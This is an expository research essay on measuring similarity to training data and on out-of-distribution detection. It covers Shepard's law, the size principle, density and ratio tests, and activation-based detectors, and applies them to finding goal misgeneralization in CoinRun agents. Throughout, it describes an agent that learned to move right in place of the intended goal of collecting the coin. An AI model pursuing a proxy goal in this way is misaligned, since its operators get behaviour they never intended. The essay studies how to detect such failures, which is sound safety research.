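The psychologist Roger Shepard studied a slightly different problem, which is closer to the one a trained model raises. Someone who learns that a thing has an important consequence, for example that a berry is edible, has to decide how far to extend this to other things. In 1987 he proposed, as a universal law of generalization, that the tendency to extend a consequence falls exponentially with psychological distance. If it falls by half over one unit of distance, it falls by half again over the next.

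Researchers infer psychological distance from behaviour rather than from a physical quantity such as a difference in wavelength. They usually use multidimensional scaling, which places objects in a space so that the pairs people confuse most often lie closest together. The version Shepard used relies only on the rank order of the pairs, so it doesn't assume that the relationship between confusion and distance is exponential.

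In *Connectionist Implementation of a Theory of Generalization*, Shepard and Kannappan set out Shepard's explanation for the law. An edible berry belongs to a kind whose members are all edible and occupy a region of psychological space called the consequential region. A learner who has found one edible berry knows that the region includes it, but not how far the region extends. A new berry is more likely to fall inside the region if it is close to the first.

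In the simplest case, the berries differ in only one way, such as size, and the region is an interval of some length s. If the interval is equally likely to lie anywhere around the first berry, the chance that it also includes a berry at distance d is 1 − d/s, or zero when d is greater than s. For any single length, this chance falls linearly with distance until it reaches zero. But the learner doesn't know the length and has to average over the possibilities. If lengths of 2, 4 and 8 are equally probable after the first berry, the three chances at distance 2 are 0%, 50% and 75%, which average 42%. The average falls to 17% at distance 4 and 8% at distance 6. The curve drops steeply at first and then flattens because only the longer intervals can include distant berries.

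Other assumptions about the lengths give roughly the same shape. A longer interval is more likely to include any given berry. If the lengths follow an exponential distribution with mean m before the learner meets any berry, then accounting for this gives exactly e^(−d/m). Shepard preferred the exponential distribution because it assumes the least about regions of unknown size.

Much evidence supports the law, including confusions between speech sounds, between circles of different sizes, and between colours, the last in both people and pigeons. *Shepard's Universal Law Supported by Honeybees in Spatial Generalization* reports that bees followed it for both the distance and the direction of a landmark. Most of these experiments used small sets of simple stimuli. *The Universal Law of Generalization Holds for Naturalistic Stimuli* (Marjieh, Jacoby and colleagues, 2023) tested the law on 605,019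 human judgements about photographs of animals, fruits and vegetables. Some participants rated how similar two pictures were. Others read that the animal in one picture had a made-up enzyme and rated how likely the animal in the other was to have it too. Exponential curves fitted both kinds of judgement well, with an average correlation of 0.96 after a correction for noise.

The two kinds of judgement correlated much less strongly with each other, at 0.71 for animals, 0.55 for fruits and 0.36 for vegetables. Noise may explain some of the gap, since each pair received only about nine ratings. Even so, how similar people find two vegetables only weakly predicts whether they will extend a property from one to the other.

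Chater and Vitányi (2003), in *The Generalized Universal Law of Generalization*, collect several objections to the law. In many data sets, confusion falls with distance along a bell-shaped (Gaussian) curve instead of the exponential curve the law predicts. They suggest that this may happen when the stimuli are hard to tell apart, because perceptual errors hide the law. They also doubt that a point in a space can represent something with parts. For example, a list of a bird's colours does not record that its beak is yellow and its claws are orange.

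They propose measuring distance by the length of the shortest computer program that turns a description of one thing into a description of the other. By this measure, a photograph and its negative are very close, although almost every pixel differs. But a program that moves the coin in a CoinRun level could be just as short, so the measure wouldn't necessarily give a warning there either.

### The size principle

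Shepard's explanation starts from a single example, whereas a model trains on many. Peterson and Griffiths (2017), in *Evidence for the size principle in semantic and perceptual domains*, describe how the psychologists Joshua Tenenbaum and Thomas Griffiths extended it in 2001. Their learner considers many hypotheses about which things share the consequence. Each hypothesis h is a set of things, and it need not be a region in a space. After n examples, the learner gives h a probability proportional to

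P(h) × (1/|h|)ⁿ

if h includes all the examples, and zero otherwise. P(h) is how plausible the hypothesis was beforehand, and |h| is the number of things in the set. To decide about a new thing, the learner adds up the probabilities of all the hypotheses that include it.

The factor 1/|h| is the size principle. If the examples are random draws from the true set, each is more probable under a small set than under a large one that also contains it. Suppose someone has a rule in mind for numbers from 1 to 100 and gives 60 as an example. There are 10 multiples of 10 and 50 even numbers, so the chance of drawing 60 is 1/10 under "multiples of 10" and 1/50 under "even". The example therefore favours "multiples of 10" by 5 to 1. Three examples, 60, 80 and 10, favour it by 5 × 5 × 5, or 125 to 1. All three are also even, but someone picking even numbers at random would rarely choose three multiples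 of 10.

Tenenbaum, in *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, tested eight people on this game. After seeing only 60, they gave most numbers fairly similar ratings, though they rated 50 slightly above 51 and 63 slightly above 43. After 60, 80, 10 and 30, they accepted multiples of 10 and rejected nearly everything else. After 60, 52, 57 and 55, which fit no simple rule, they accepted numbers in about that range, and their ratings fell below one half for numbers more than 2 or 3 outside it. A model with the size principle accounted for 91% of the variation in the ratings. A version that only counted shared features accounted for 74%, and one that always chose the smallest set accounted for 47%.

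The size of a hypothesis can't fully explain how people generalize. "Multiples of 10 except 40 and 90" has 8 members, so the four examples 60, 80, 10 and 30 favour it over "multiples of 10" by about 2.4 to 1. This contrived rule fits all the evidence, as "grue" does, but people ignore it because they find it implausible from the start. The theory represents this as a low prior, P(h), but doesn't explain it.

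The principle also depends on how someone chose the examples. If they picked a number from the whole range and only then checked it against the rule, the number rules out sets that don't include it but doesn't favour small sets over large ones. The odds between "multiples of 10" and "even" then stay at 1 to 1, however many multiples of 10 turn up.

Peterson and Griffiths tested the size principle on similarity ratings, where it implies that a shared feature counts for more when few things have it. They estimated the weight of each feature in 15 sets of words, and features shared by more things tended to have smaller weights, with an average correlation of −0.43. The average was −0.63 for 17 further sets of words and about −0.42 for five sets of photographs. The strength of the effect varied a lot, and one set of animals showed no effect. Peterson and Griffiths could not explain the variation.

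### Three consequences for an off-distribution test

This research suggests that similarity to training may be asymmetric. For example, a learner might consider only "even" and "multiples of 10" and find them equally plausible at first. After seeing 60, the learner favours "multiples of 10" by 5 to 1, so 62 has a 1 in 6 chance of belonging to the same set. After seeing 62, only "even" is left, so 60 is certain to belong. The two chances differ even though the distance between 60 and 62 is the same in both directions.

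CoinRun may have a similar asymmetry. An agent trained with coins at the right-hand end of the level ran past coins elsewhere, but one trained with scattered coins would presumably still collect a coin at the end. A symmetric measure of similarity gives both changes the same number. In a language model, training on one kind of case could also affect a second kind more than training on the second affects the first.

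Similarity to training also depends on the whole training set, not just the nearest example. In the number game, 59 is one step from the nearest example whether the examples are 60, 80, 10 and 30 or 60, 52, 57 and 55. Based on the pattern Tenenbaum found, people would reject 59 in the first case and accept it in the second. A detector that measures only the distance to the nearest example would give 59 the same score in both cases.

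A single counterexample can have a large effect too. Shepard and Kannappan built a small network with 20 inputs arranged in a line and rewarded its response to inputs 10 and 12. The response spread to neighbouring inputs. When they then presented input 9 without a reward, the response to it dropped sharply. They designed the network to implement Shepard's theory, so the result illustrates the theory but isn't independent evidence for it. Still, it resembles what happened when Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels.

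Narrow training data can also justify narrower generalization, even when the data is plentiful. For example, every training level might have its coin within 5 steps of the right-hand wall. One hypothesis is that moving right is rewarded when the coin is within 5 steps of the wall, and another is that it is rewarded when the coin is within 10. If the levels are random samples of the cases where moving right is rewarded, each level favours the narrower hypothesis by 2 to 1, and ten levels favour it by 1,024 to 1. If the coins had instead been spread over 20 steps, ten levels would favour a 20-step limit over a 25-step limit by only about 9 to 1. Extra training levels can therefore make this learner less likely to generalize to a new situation, whereas under a nearest-example measure they can only bring the situation closer or leave it where it was.

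### What may not apply to trained networks

All of these judgements came from people and animals, and the CoinRun agent did not behave like the learner in the last example. It trained on 100,000 levels with the coin at the right-hand end. A person who assumed these were a random sample of the levels where moving right is rewarded would have become almost certain that it is rewarded only when the coin is there. The agent kept moving right wherever the coin was. The size principle may therefore be a better guide to how far the training data justify relying on a goal than to how far a network will pursue it. A tester could use it to flag levels where the coin has been moved, but only after deciding that the coin's position might matter.

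Shepard's explanation also assumes that natural selection shaped psychological space so that natural kinds are not, on average, stretched in any particular direction. A network's internal space comes from training, which doesn't guarantee this property. If training never rewarded the network for distinguishing the coin from the end of the level, the two may lie very close together in that space.

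Artificial networks do have generalization curves of their own, but they need not have Shepard's shape. Nurisso, Fernando and colleagues (2025), in *Bound by semanticity*, studied systems that can detect similarity only within a limited distance. They considered two tasks, choosing which of two inputs is closer to a third and recognizing which of two inputs has appeared again. If b is the average share of all inputs that lie within the limit, and the inputs are evenly spread, the chances of success are:

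P(choosing the closer input) = 1/2 + b − b²

P(recognizing the repeated input) = 1 − b/2

When b is close to zero, recognition is nearly perfect but choosing the closer input is a guess. When b is one half, both are correct 75% of the time. Nurisso and colleagues trained a small network whose performance closely followed the curves they had calculated for similarity that falls in a straight line instead of exponentially. They found the same trade-off in an image classifier and in large models that handle both pictures and text. The human curve therefore can't replace measuring how widely a particular network generalizes.

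Even an accurate curve would not show which goal a model has learned. Shepard's law describes how strongly a learner extends a response to new situations, and a short psychological distance means that the response will probably carry over. In CoinRun, the agent ran past the moved coins because its learned response carried over to the new levels.

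## Similarity of raw inputs

The simplest notion of similarity compares a model's inputs before the model processes them. For an agent playing CoinRun, these inputs are the colours of the pixels on the screen. The usual methods fit a probability distribution to all the training inputs and check how well a new input agrees with it, rather than looking for the nearest training example.

### Low density and atypicality

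Many quantities, such as a person's height, can take any value in a range, so the probability of any exact value is zero. Statisticians instead use probability density, which is multiplied by the width of a narrow interval around a value to give the probability of landing in that interval. A density test flags an input x if its density p(x), often called its likelihood, is below a threshold. The tester might set the threshold so that 95% of training inputs pass. Christopher Bishop proposed the test for neural networks in 1994. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) explains the intuition behind it, which is that a model probably saw too few examples in a low-density region to make reliable decisions there.

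The density test treats the densest point as the most normal input, which can be a mistake when an input consists of many numbers. For example, if each digit in a string of 100 is 1 with probability 75% and otherwise 0, the most probable string is 100 ones. It is 3²⁵, or about 850 billion, times as probable as any particular string with 75 ones and 25 zeros. But a string of 100 ones almost never occurs, while some string with exactly 75 ones occurs about 9% of the time because there are so many of them.

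A typicality test therefore flags inputs with unusually high density as well as those with unusually low density. It passes x if

|−log p(x) − H| ≤ ε

Here −log p(x) is the surprise of the input, H is the average surprise, or entropy, and ε is a tolerance. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) turned this idea from information theory into a practical test for image models in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*. They estimated H from the training images and set ε by measuring how much the average surprise in samples of held-out images differed from H.

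### The failures of 2018 and 2019

By the late 2010s, neural networks could estimate densities for whole images, and density tests looked promising. Nalisnick and colleagues trained one such network, Glow, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. The network gave higher densities to photographs of house numbers from another dataset, SVHN, than to the CIFAR-10 photographs, though the researchers had expected the house numbers to receive low densities.

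Surprise here is measured in bits per dimension, the total surprise of an image divided by the number of values in it. New CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.464 and house numbers only 2.389. Each image contains 3,072 values, so the gap is about 3,300 bits, or a factor of 2³³⁰⁰ in density. A Glow model trained on pictures of clothing also gave higher densities to handwritten digits, and two other kinds of network made the same errors. A model trained on house numbers, however, did not give higher densities to CIFAR-10.

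*Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2019) reported that using density as a detector gave an AUROC of 0.095 for house numbers and 0.091 for handwritten digits, where random guessing would give 0.5. It also found a reason. In the pictures of clothing and digits, density depended mostly on how much of the image was black background (a correlation of 0.85). Black pixels are easy to predict, and digits have more of them around the edges than shirts do.

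*Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* put the point more generally. In that 2021 paper, Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem showed that the average log-density of the training data P minus that of foreign data Q, under a model M, is

KL(Q‖M) − KL(P‖M) + H(Q) − H(P)

The KL terms measure how badly the model fits each distribution, with zero for a perfect fit. The density test works on average only if the total is positive. Suppose the model fits the training data perfectly and misfits the foreign data by 2,000 bits, but the foreign data have 3,000 bits less entropy because they are simpler. The total is then −1,000 bits, so the foreign data look more normal on average than the training data.

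An experiment in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) supports this. When they added faint random noise to the house numbers, the AUROC of a density test rose almost to 1. The noise made the pictures harder to predict without changing what they showed. In another version, the density model received only noise, which was stronger for images that a separate network rated as less like the training set. This worked about as well as giving it the noisy images, so the separate network must have been detecting the unfamiliar images.

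Researchers disagree about whether the density models were at fault. *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) argues that they were. The source of CIFAR-10 would not be expected to produce an image of a house number, so its true density there should be zero. A very small error is enough to make a model rate foreign images as more likely than training images. Suppose there are a million possible training images, all equally probable, and 10,000 foreign ones. If a model wrongly moves 1% of the probability to the foreign images, spread evenly, each of them gets a probability of one in a million, and each training image gets slightly less. The model would still generate proper training images 99% of the time. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024)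 describes the same situation geometrically. Simple images can occupy such a thin region that a model gives them a very high density but almost no total probability.

Another explanation, based on typicality, is that the models may be fine and the density test is wrong. Glow never generates house numbers, just as the string of 100 ones never turns up. The typicality test detected the foreign images in several cases where density had failed, but its results for the same two datasets varied drastically between models. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) reports good results from a generalized version of the test and concludes that the earlier failures don't clearly show that the models were miscalibrated.

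Zhang and colleagues reply that typicality tests may succeed by compensating for the models' errors. They also consider the typical set arbitrary. Replacing one of its mixed strings with the string of 100 ones would give a set that is just as small and slightly more probable. The removed string would then count as abnormal, though nothing distinguishes it from the other mixed strings. This is a good objection to defining normal as typical, but typicality tests can still be useful.

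New methods for the problem were still appearing in August 2026, when *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) proposed using many likelihood values from inside a model instead of a single total.

### Why a perfect density model would not settle it

Better models would remove the errors that Zhang and colleagues describe. Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that this would not be enough, because density depends on the coordinates in which someone describes the data. If z = f(x) is a reversible change of coordinate, the density of z is

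p(z) = p(x) / |f′(x)|

where f′(x) is the rate at which z changes with x. With several coordinates, a quantity called the Jacobian determinant takes the place of f′(x). The probability of any set of cases stays the same. But where f stretches the scale, that probability is spread over a wider interval and the density falls, and where f squeezes the scale, the density rises.

Suppose x lies between 0 and 1 and has density 2x. The density is 1.8 at x = 0.9 and 0.2 at x = 0.1, nine times as high at the first point. If we describe the same points by z = x², as when we describe square tiles by area instead of side length, we divide the old density by the rate at which z changes with x. That rate is 2x, so the new density is 2x / 2x = 1 everywhere. With z = x⁴ the rate is 4x³, and the density is 2x / 4x³ = 1 / (2x²), which is higher at x = 0.1 than at x = 0.9.

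| Coordinate | Density at x = 0.1 | Density at x = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| x | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| x² | 1 | 1 |
| x⁴ | 50 | 0.62 |

Under a density test, x = 0.1 would be the more unusual case in the first row and x = 0.9 in the last. The typicality test doesn't help, because every case in the middle row is exactly as surprising as the average and so passes.

Le Lan and Dinh prove that, under mild conditions, we can give each point any positive density by stretching a single coordinate. With two or more coordinates, we can even swap the densities of a normal and an abnormal point without changing the overall distribution. So training a network to map its inputs to a standard bell curve doesn't guarantee that abnormal inputs end up in the tails.

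Le Lan and Dinh propose a principle of invariance: given unlimited data and a perfect model, whether an input is judged off-distribution should not depend on which reversible description of it the tester uses. They reason that the judgment is about the thing itself, and that reversible descriptions of it contain the same information. Density and typicality tests violate this principle. Classifiers satisfy it in ideal conditions, since a perfect rule for recognizing dogs in one image format can be translated into another.

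Even ordinary pixel values depend on people's decisions, because manufacturers tune the response of film and sensors, and software adjusts the contrast. This weakens the objection that some coordinates are natural, which appeals to the fact that nobody describes a picture by the fourth power of its brightness values. Some changes of coordinates are harmless, since shifting or rescaling all the values evenly, say from 0–255 to 0–1, leaves the order of densities unchanged. But a perfect density model can give odd results even in ordinary pixel values. Le Lan and Dinh built an image from 15,625 pixels, nearly all of them close to black, with about one in a thousand white and one in ten thousand a particular dark grey. A viewer would pick out the white pixels, but a density test flags only the dark grey ones. The near-black pixels are spread over a thousand times as much of the colour range as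 the white ones, so the two groups have the same density.

A tester may still have good reasons to prefer one set of coordinates, but giving those reasons requires knowing which differences matter. The tester is then using prior knowledge to settle what the density was supposed to settle. The same problem arose with the ugly duckling theorem, where the order of the levels depended on which features one started with.

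Zhang and colleagues raise a stronger objection. If an input could never come from the training source, its true density is zero in any coordinates. Le Lan and Dinh answer that adding even slight Gaussian noise to the data makes every density positive, and that practical models already assign some probability to all possible inputs. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can test whether two real datasets are completely separate. Where they are separate, the objection holds, but only for a perfect model and only for the question of whether an input came from the training source. Such a model would assign zero density to every kind of novel input, so its densities couldn't distinguish one kind from another.

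Some experiments also suggest that inaccurate density estimates aren't the main difficulty. Zhang and colleagues treated a trained Glow model as the true source, so they knew its density exactly, and used photographs of celebrities as foreign data. The exact density gave an AUROC of 0.96, and a rough copy of the model gave 0.98. Li and colleagues deliberately made a density model of image features fit its training data less well, and its detection steadily improved.

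### Comparing two densities

Dividing one density by another removes the dependence on coordinates. Suppose the training density is 2x and an alternative source has density 1 everywhere between 0 and 1. At x = 0.9, the ratio of training to alternative density is 1.8. After the change to x², the training density is 1 and the alternative density is 1 / (2 × 0.9), or about 0.56, so the ratio is still 1.8. The change divides both densities by the rate of change of x², which cancels in the ratio.

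We can also use the ratio to answer a more sensible question, which is how likely an input is to have come from one source instead of another. By Bayes' rule, those odds are the prior odds multiplied by the ratio of the two sources' densities. As Li and colleagues point out, we can't in general infer anything about this ratio from the training density alone.

Kasieczka, Mastandrea and colleagues (2022), in *Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations*, compared the two approaches in the search for signs of unknown particles. They simulated ordinary events as a bell curve centred on 0 and new events as one centred on 1. Two detectors that relied on density did reasonably well in the original coordinates. They failed to find the new events after a change of coordinates that spread the ordinary events evenly, and systematically discarded the new events after a different change. A detector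 that estimated a ratio performed equally well in all three coordinate systems, but it had an advantage because its training data included a sample in which 10% of the events were new.

A density ratio requires choosing an alternative distribution, and the verdict can depend on that choice. With an alternative density of 2(1 − x), the point x = 0.9 is nine times as dense in training as in the alternative, and x = 0.1 is a ninth as dense. With an alternative of 3x², the ratios are about 0.74 and 6.7, so x = 0.9 becomes the more suspicious point. The plain density test also has an implicit alternative, since it is equivalent to a ratio test whose alternative is uniform in whatever coordinates the tester uses.

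Zhang and colleagues prove that every test needs some assumption of this kind, because for any score there are foreign distributions that it can't detect better than chance. For example, suppose the training data are pairs of numbers from a round bell curve centred on zero. A foreign source produces the same pairs but flips the sign of the second number whenever the two signs differ. Its points fill only two of the four quadrants, but each is as far from the centre as before. Each point therefore has the same density under the training distribution, so a density test can't detect the change.

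Ren and colleagues made their alternative by randomly altering some pixels in the training images and fitting a second model to the result. The alterations damaged the objects but left the general statistics of the background mostly intact, so dividing the first model's density by the second's cancelled much of the background's influence. The AUROC rose from 0.091 to 0.996 for handwritten digits and from 0.095 to 0.931 for house numbers. These large improvements depend on the assumption that only the objects matter. The researchers also used another set of foreign images to choose how many pixels to alter.

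### Text

A text is a sequence of separate symbols, so each possible string has a probability instead of a density, and renaming the symbols doesn't change that probability. Le Lan and Dinh point out that a similar arbitrariness still arises when someone decides which strings count as the same. Tokenization, the division of text into units, is one such choice, and the language of the text is another.

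Paraphrases are the clearest case. Suppose 10% of the messages in a training set ask for a refund, in 1,000 equally common wordings, and 0.1% are an automatic error notice that always has the same wording. Each wording of the refund request has a probability of 0.01%, a tenth of the error notice's, so a probability test would rate a routine request as more unusual than the rare notice. Adding up the probabilities of all the refund requests solves this, but somebody first has to decide which messages mean the same thing. The opposite problem also occurs, since "Delete the old files" and "Don't delete the old files" differ by one word but call for opposite actions.

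The statistical problems that affect images also affect discrete data. Ren and colleagues trained a model on DNA sequences from known bacteria, written in the letters A, C, G and T, and tested it on bacteria discovered later. The probability the model gave a sequence depended heavily on its share of Gs and Cs, which is a poor indicator of whether the species is new. Using this probability to detect new bacteria gave an AUROC of 0.626, and using a likelihood ratio instead raised it only to 0.755.

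### A pixel count for CoinRun

TorchWM's *Procgen*, the documentation of a software library that includes CoinRun, gives the frame size as 64 by 64 pixels, or 4,096 in total. Suppose the background fills 60% of a frame and the coin fills a 5-by-5-pixel square. A new background can then change about 2,460 pixels, while moving the coin changes at most 50, the 25 it used to cover and the 25 it covers now. In many frames, moving the coin changes no pixels, because the screen shows only the part of the level around the character and the coin is out of view.

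By this count, the new background is about fifty times further from training than the moved coin. For the goal question, the moved coin should count as further, since only it can distinguish between the two goals. A threshold low enough to flag the moved coin would also flag every new background and new ordinary levels, which change far more than 50 pixels. The count still has some use, because a new background did make one agent lose much of its skill, and a large change in pixels might help predict such a loss.

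A density model can do better than a pixel count, because it can learn that the coin is always at the right-hand end. A perfect model would assign zero density to a frame with a moved coin, but also to one with an entirely new background. If an imperfect model gives the coin's new position a probability of one in a million, the move adds about 20 bits to the frame's surprisal. The CIFAR-10 photographs averaged more than 10,000 bits each, and a CoinRun frame contains four times as many values, so ordinary variation in the scenery could easily hide a difference of 20 bits.

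A ratio could isolate the effect of the coin's position. The alternative would be a set of levels with the same scenery as in training but the coin in a random reachable place, much like the levels Langosco and colleagues used for their test. If both models assign the scenery the same probability, it cancels, and only the coin's position affects the ratio. With 100 equally likely places, the ratio of the training probability to the alternative probability is 100 for a coin at the right-hand end and zero for a coin anywhere else. But the tester can only construct this alternative after suspecting that the coin's position matters.

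## Similarity in the model's own representation

A detector can compare what the model computes from the pixels instead of the pixels themselves. Each layer of a neural network turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers, called activations, and the last layer produces the answer. A network that has learned to recognize dogs should produce similar activations for a dog on grass and a dog on snow, even though most of the pixels differ. In CoinRun, a new background changes far more pixels than a moved coin does, so a measure of similarity that ignored the background and responded to the coin would be useful. Comparing activations can provide such a measure only if the agent has learned to represent the coin.

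### Distance between activations

Detectors of this kind usually read the penultimate layer, the one just before the output. They treat its activations as the coordinates of a point and measure how far the point for a new input lies from the points for the training inputs. A common choice is the Mahalanobis distance, which takes account of how the training points are spread out. Li and colleagues give the score for a classifier as

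s(x) = −min over classes c of (z − μ_c) Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)ᵀ

Here z is the list of activations for the input x, and μ_c is the average of these lists over training inputs of class c. The covariance matrix Σ measures how much each activation varies and which ones rise and fall together. An input far from every class gets a very negative score, and the detector flags it.

Suppose a CoinRun agent had only two activations, a for how strongly it registers a coin and b for how strongly it registers the end wall. We measure both from their training averages and scale them to have a variance of 1. The coin is always next to the wall in training, so a and b have a high correlation, say 0.9. If we treat all training frames as one class, the squared distance is

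(a² − 1.8ab + b²) / 0.19

A frame that shows both the coin and the wall might have a = 1 and b = 1, which gives a squared distance of about 1. A frame with a coin but no wall might have a = 1 and b = −1, which gives a squared distance of 3.8 / 0.19 = 20. Both points are the same straight-line distance from the centre. If the training points follow a bell curve, only about one training frame in 22,000 has a squared distance of 20 or more. The combination of activations is unusual even though neither is unusual by itself, so this detector would flag the moved coin as soon as it came into view.

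If the agent had no activation for the coin, the detector could use only b = −1. The squared distance would then be 1, and nearly a third of training frames are at least that far from the average. To the detector, a frame with the moved coin would look like any frame from the middle of a level.

### Scores based on confidence

The main alternative is to use the model's output. A classifier computes a number called a logit for each label, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities by dividing each label's e^(logit) by the sum of e^(logit) over all labels. With logits of 4 for "cat", 1 for "truck" and 0 for "airplane", the probability of "cat" is about 94%. The usual confidence score is the highest probability. Other scores use the highest logit or the entropy, which is large when the probabilities are spread evenly. These scores can disagree. For example, logits of 0, −3 and −4 also give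 "cat" a probability of about 94%, but the highest logit is 0 instead of 4.

Anthony and Kamnitsas (2024), in *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs*, compared distance and confidence on medical images. They trained classifiers on skin photographs without rulers and ultrasound scans without written annotations, then tested them on images with rulers or annotations. They measured distance in an early layer, which suits simple marks such as a ruler. The table gives the AUROC of each score for one type of network.

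| Test images | Score | Detecting the new object | Detecting wrong diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin, with ruler | Mahalanobis distance | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Skin, with ruler | Highest probability | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| Ultrasound, with annotation | Mahalanobis distance | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Ultrasound, with annotation | Highest probability | 0.56 | 0.66 |

Distance was better on the source question and confidence was better on the performance question, though confidence's advantage was small for the skin photographs. Anthony and Kamnitsas recommend using both, which makes the remaining diagnoses more reliable but rejects more images. They also made a copy of each image with the ruler or annotation removed, and found that some diagnoses were correct only when the object was present. These made up a larger share of the diagnoses that remained after filtering by confidence. A score can therefore do well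 on the performance question by keeping diagnoses that are right for the wrong reason.

According to Li and colleagues, confidence scores mix up uncertainty about an input's label with uncertainty about whether the input comes from the training source. Some photographs in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, contain several objects and could have several labels, so classifiers are unsure about them even though they come from the training source. Confidence scores separated these photographs from foreign ones with an AUROC of only about 0.6. A model can also be sure about a foreign input. Across 14 image models, a confidence threshold that accepted 95% of ordinary images also accepted, on average, more than 60% of foreign ones. A language model that judged whether one sentence follows from another was 96.3% accurate, but the same kind of threshold accepted more than 90% of the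 examples from two other datasets.

Goal misgeneralization makes this worse. An agent that has learned to move right has no reason to be less confident when it sees a coin on a ledge, because moving right is still an obvious choice. Low confidence is a sign that the agent has no clear choice of action, but an agent competently pursuing a proxy goal usually has one.

### Missing features and irrelevant ones

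One weakness of distance-based detectors is that the network may not have learned the features that distinguish foreign inputs from ordinary ones. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on pictures of airplanes, cats and trucks until it was 95% accurate, then showed it dogs. The network could tell cats from vehicles without learning what separates cats from dogs, so its activations for the two animals almost entirely overlapped. The Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

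Li and colleagues measured how much of a detector's error comes from missing features by using an oracle, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations for both ordinary and foreign inputs. A real detector has no foreign examples to learn from, so the oracle approximates the best that any detector using those activations could do. Even the oracle could not fully separate difficult foreign images from ordinary ones, and they call this remaining error irreducible error.

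The other weakness is that a network may represent the right features among many irrelevant ones. The Mahalanobis distance adjusts for the spread of the training points and then weights every direction equally. Suppose the CoinRun agent has 100 further activations that vary independently of the coin and the wall. The squared distance of an ordinary frame then averages 102, with a standard deviation of about 14, while a frame with a coin but no wall averages 120. The AUROC falls from almost 1 to about 0.8. With 1,000 further activations, it falls to about 0.6, even though the agent still represents the coin just as clearly.

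Li and colleagues found the same problem in real networks. They looked for the directions in which the combined set of ordinary and foreign activations varied most, and kept whichever number of directions, from 32 to 256, gave the best detection. This raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. But selecting the directions required examples of the foreign images, and directions that helped with one foreign dataset made detection worse on others. Goodman's complaint about similarity therefore applies inside a network too, because someone still has to decide which differences matter.

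The size of a difference between activations doesn't show how much it affects the model's output either. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks to report two features of a list of 32 zeros and ones. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four others was odd or even. The networks learned both perfectly, but the easy feature accounted for far more of the variation in the activations. A plot of the activations along the two directions with the most variation showed only two clusters, one for each value of the easy feature.

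Straight-line distance would therefore reflect the easy feature almost exclusively. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for this by enlarging directions with little variation, but those directions may also contain noise. Li and colleagues improved detection by moving Σ towards the identity matrix, which made their density model fit less well and brought the Mahalanobis distance closer to straight-line distance. That result covers one network and one kind of test, so it doesn't show that straight-line distance is better in general. In CoinRun the correction might be needed, because "move right" is plausibly easier to compute than the position of a coin.

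### Asking for help in CoinRun

Trinh and colleagues tested both kinds of score on goal misgeneralization. They trained one agent on ordinary CoinRun levels and a second, the expert, on levels with moved coins. The first agent then played 1,000 levels with moved coins and could ask the expert to choose its action at any step. A run earned 10 points if the agent reached the coin and nothing otherwise. The researchers compared methods that asked equally often, because an agent that always asked would play exactly as the expert does.

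Five of the methods used the agent's probabilities for its possible actions. The agent asked for help when

- its highest probability was low
- its highest logit was low
- the probability of the action it had picked was low
- the logit of that action was low
- the entropy of its action probabilities was high.

The researchers set each threshold from values recorded on training levels. All five methods did better than no help, with no significant difference among them. But the agent mostly asked for help at the far right wall, after it had already passed the coin, and rarely when it met the coin in the middle of a level.

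Two other methods used Deep SVDD, an anomaly detector that trains a network to map ordinary inputs into as small a sphere as possible and flags inputs that land far from the centre. One version used the raw images and did barely better than the action-based methods, possibly because a coin takes up so few pixels. The other used the agent's penultimate activations and did clearly better, but the researchers found no correlation between its requests for help and the appearance of a coin in the middle of the level.

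Asking for help at random worked better than all five action-based methods and about as well as the two anomaly detectors. Trinh and colleagues suspect that random requests did well because they were spread over the whole level, so the expert often took over before the agent had passed the coin. The gain over no help is therefore evidence that the expert was useful, not that the scores detected anything about the coin.

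To find out how much better a method could be, Trinh and colleagues trained two reference policies on the test levels. At each step, a policy decided whether the agent or the expert would act, and it learned from the rewards. This training would be unrealistic in practice because it uses the situations that the detector is supposed to recognize as new. Both policies far outperformed every other method, and even the expert playing alone.

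| What the reference policy read | Requests with the coin present | Requests with the coin absent |
|---|---|---|
| Raw images | 11.4% of steps | 0% of steps |
| The agent's activations | 6.1% of steps | 13.4% of steps |

The policy that read images had learned to ask for help when a coin appeared. The policy that read activations instead asked near ledges, where the expert could choose a good landing place and where coins in the test levels often lay. Trinh and colleagues concluded from this that the agent's internal state doesn't represent the coin at all.

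That conclusion goes further than the evidence. Trinh and colleagues inferred from the policies' behaviour that the activations lacked the coin's location, but a policy can ignore information available to it, especially when another strategy already earns a high reward. The rates in the second row also differ by a factor of two, so the activations contained something related to the coin's presence, though it may only have been the shape of the surrounding terrain. Training a simple classifier to locate the coin from the activations would be a more direct test.

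### Later work on when to ask

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to 23 methods and 19 environments, including games, mazes and a simulated robot arm. No method came first in more than three environments, and asking at random, at a rate tuned in advance, was again among the strongest. Scores based on logits did significantly better than Deep SVDD in 10 of the 19, so the earlier advantage of the activation-based detector did not hold here. Among reference policies trained on the test environments, those that read the raw observations beat those limited to the agent's hidden activations or action probabilities in 15 environments. But the CoinRun levels in this benchmark differed in difficulty, so the results mostly concern loss of skill and are only indirect evidence about a wrong goal.

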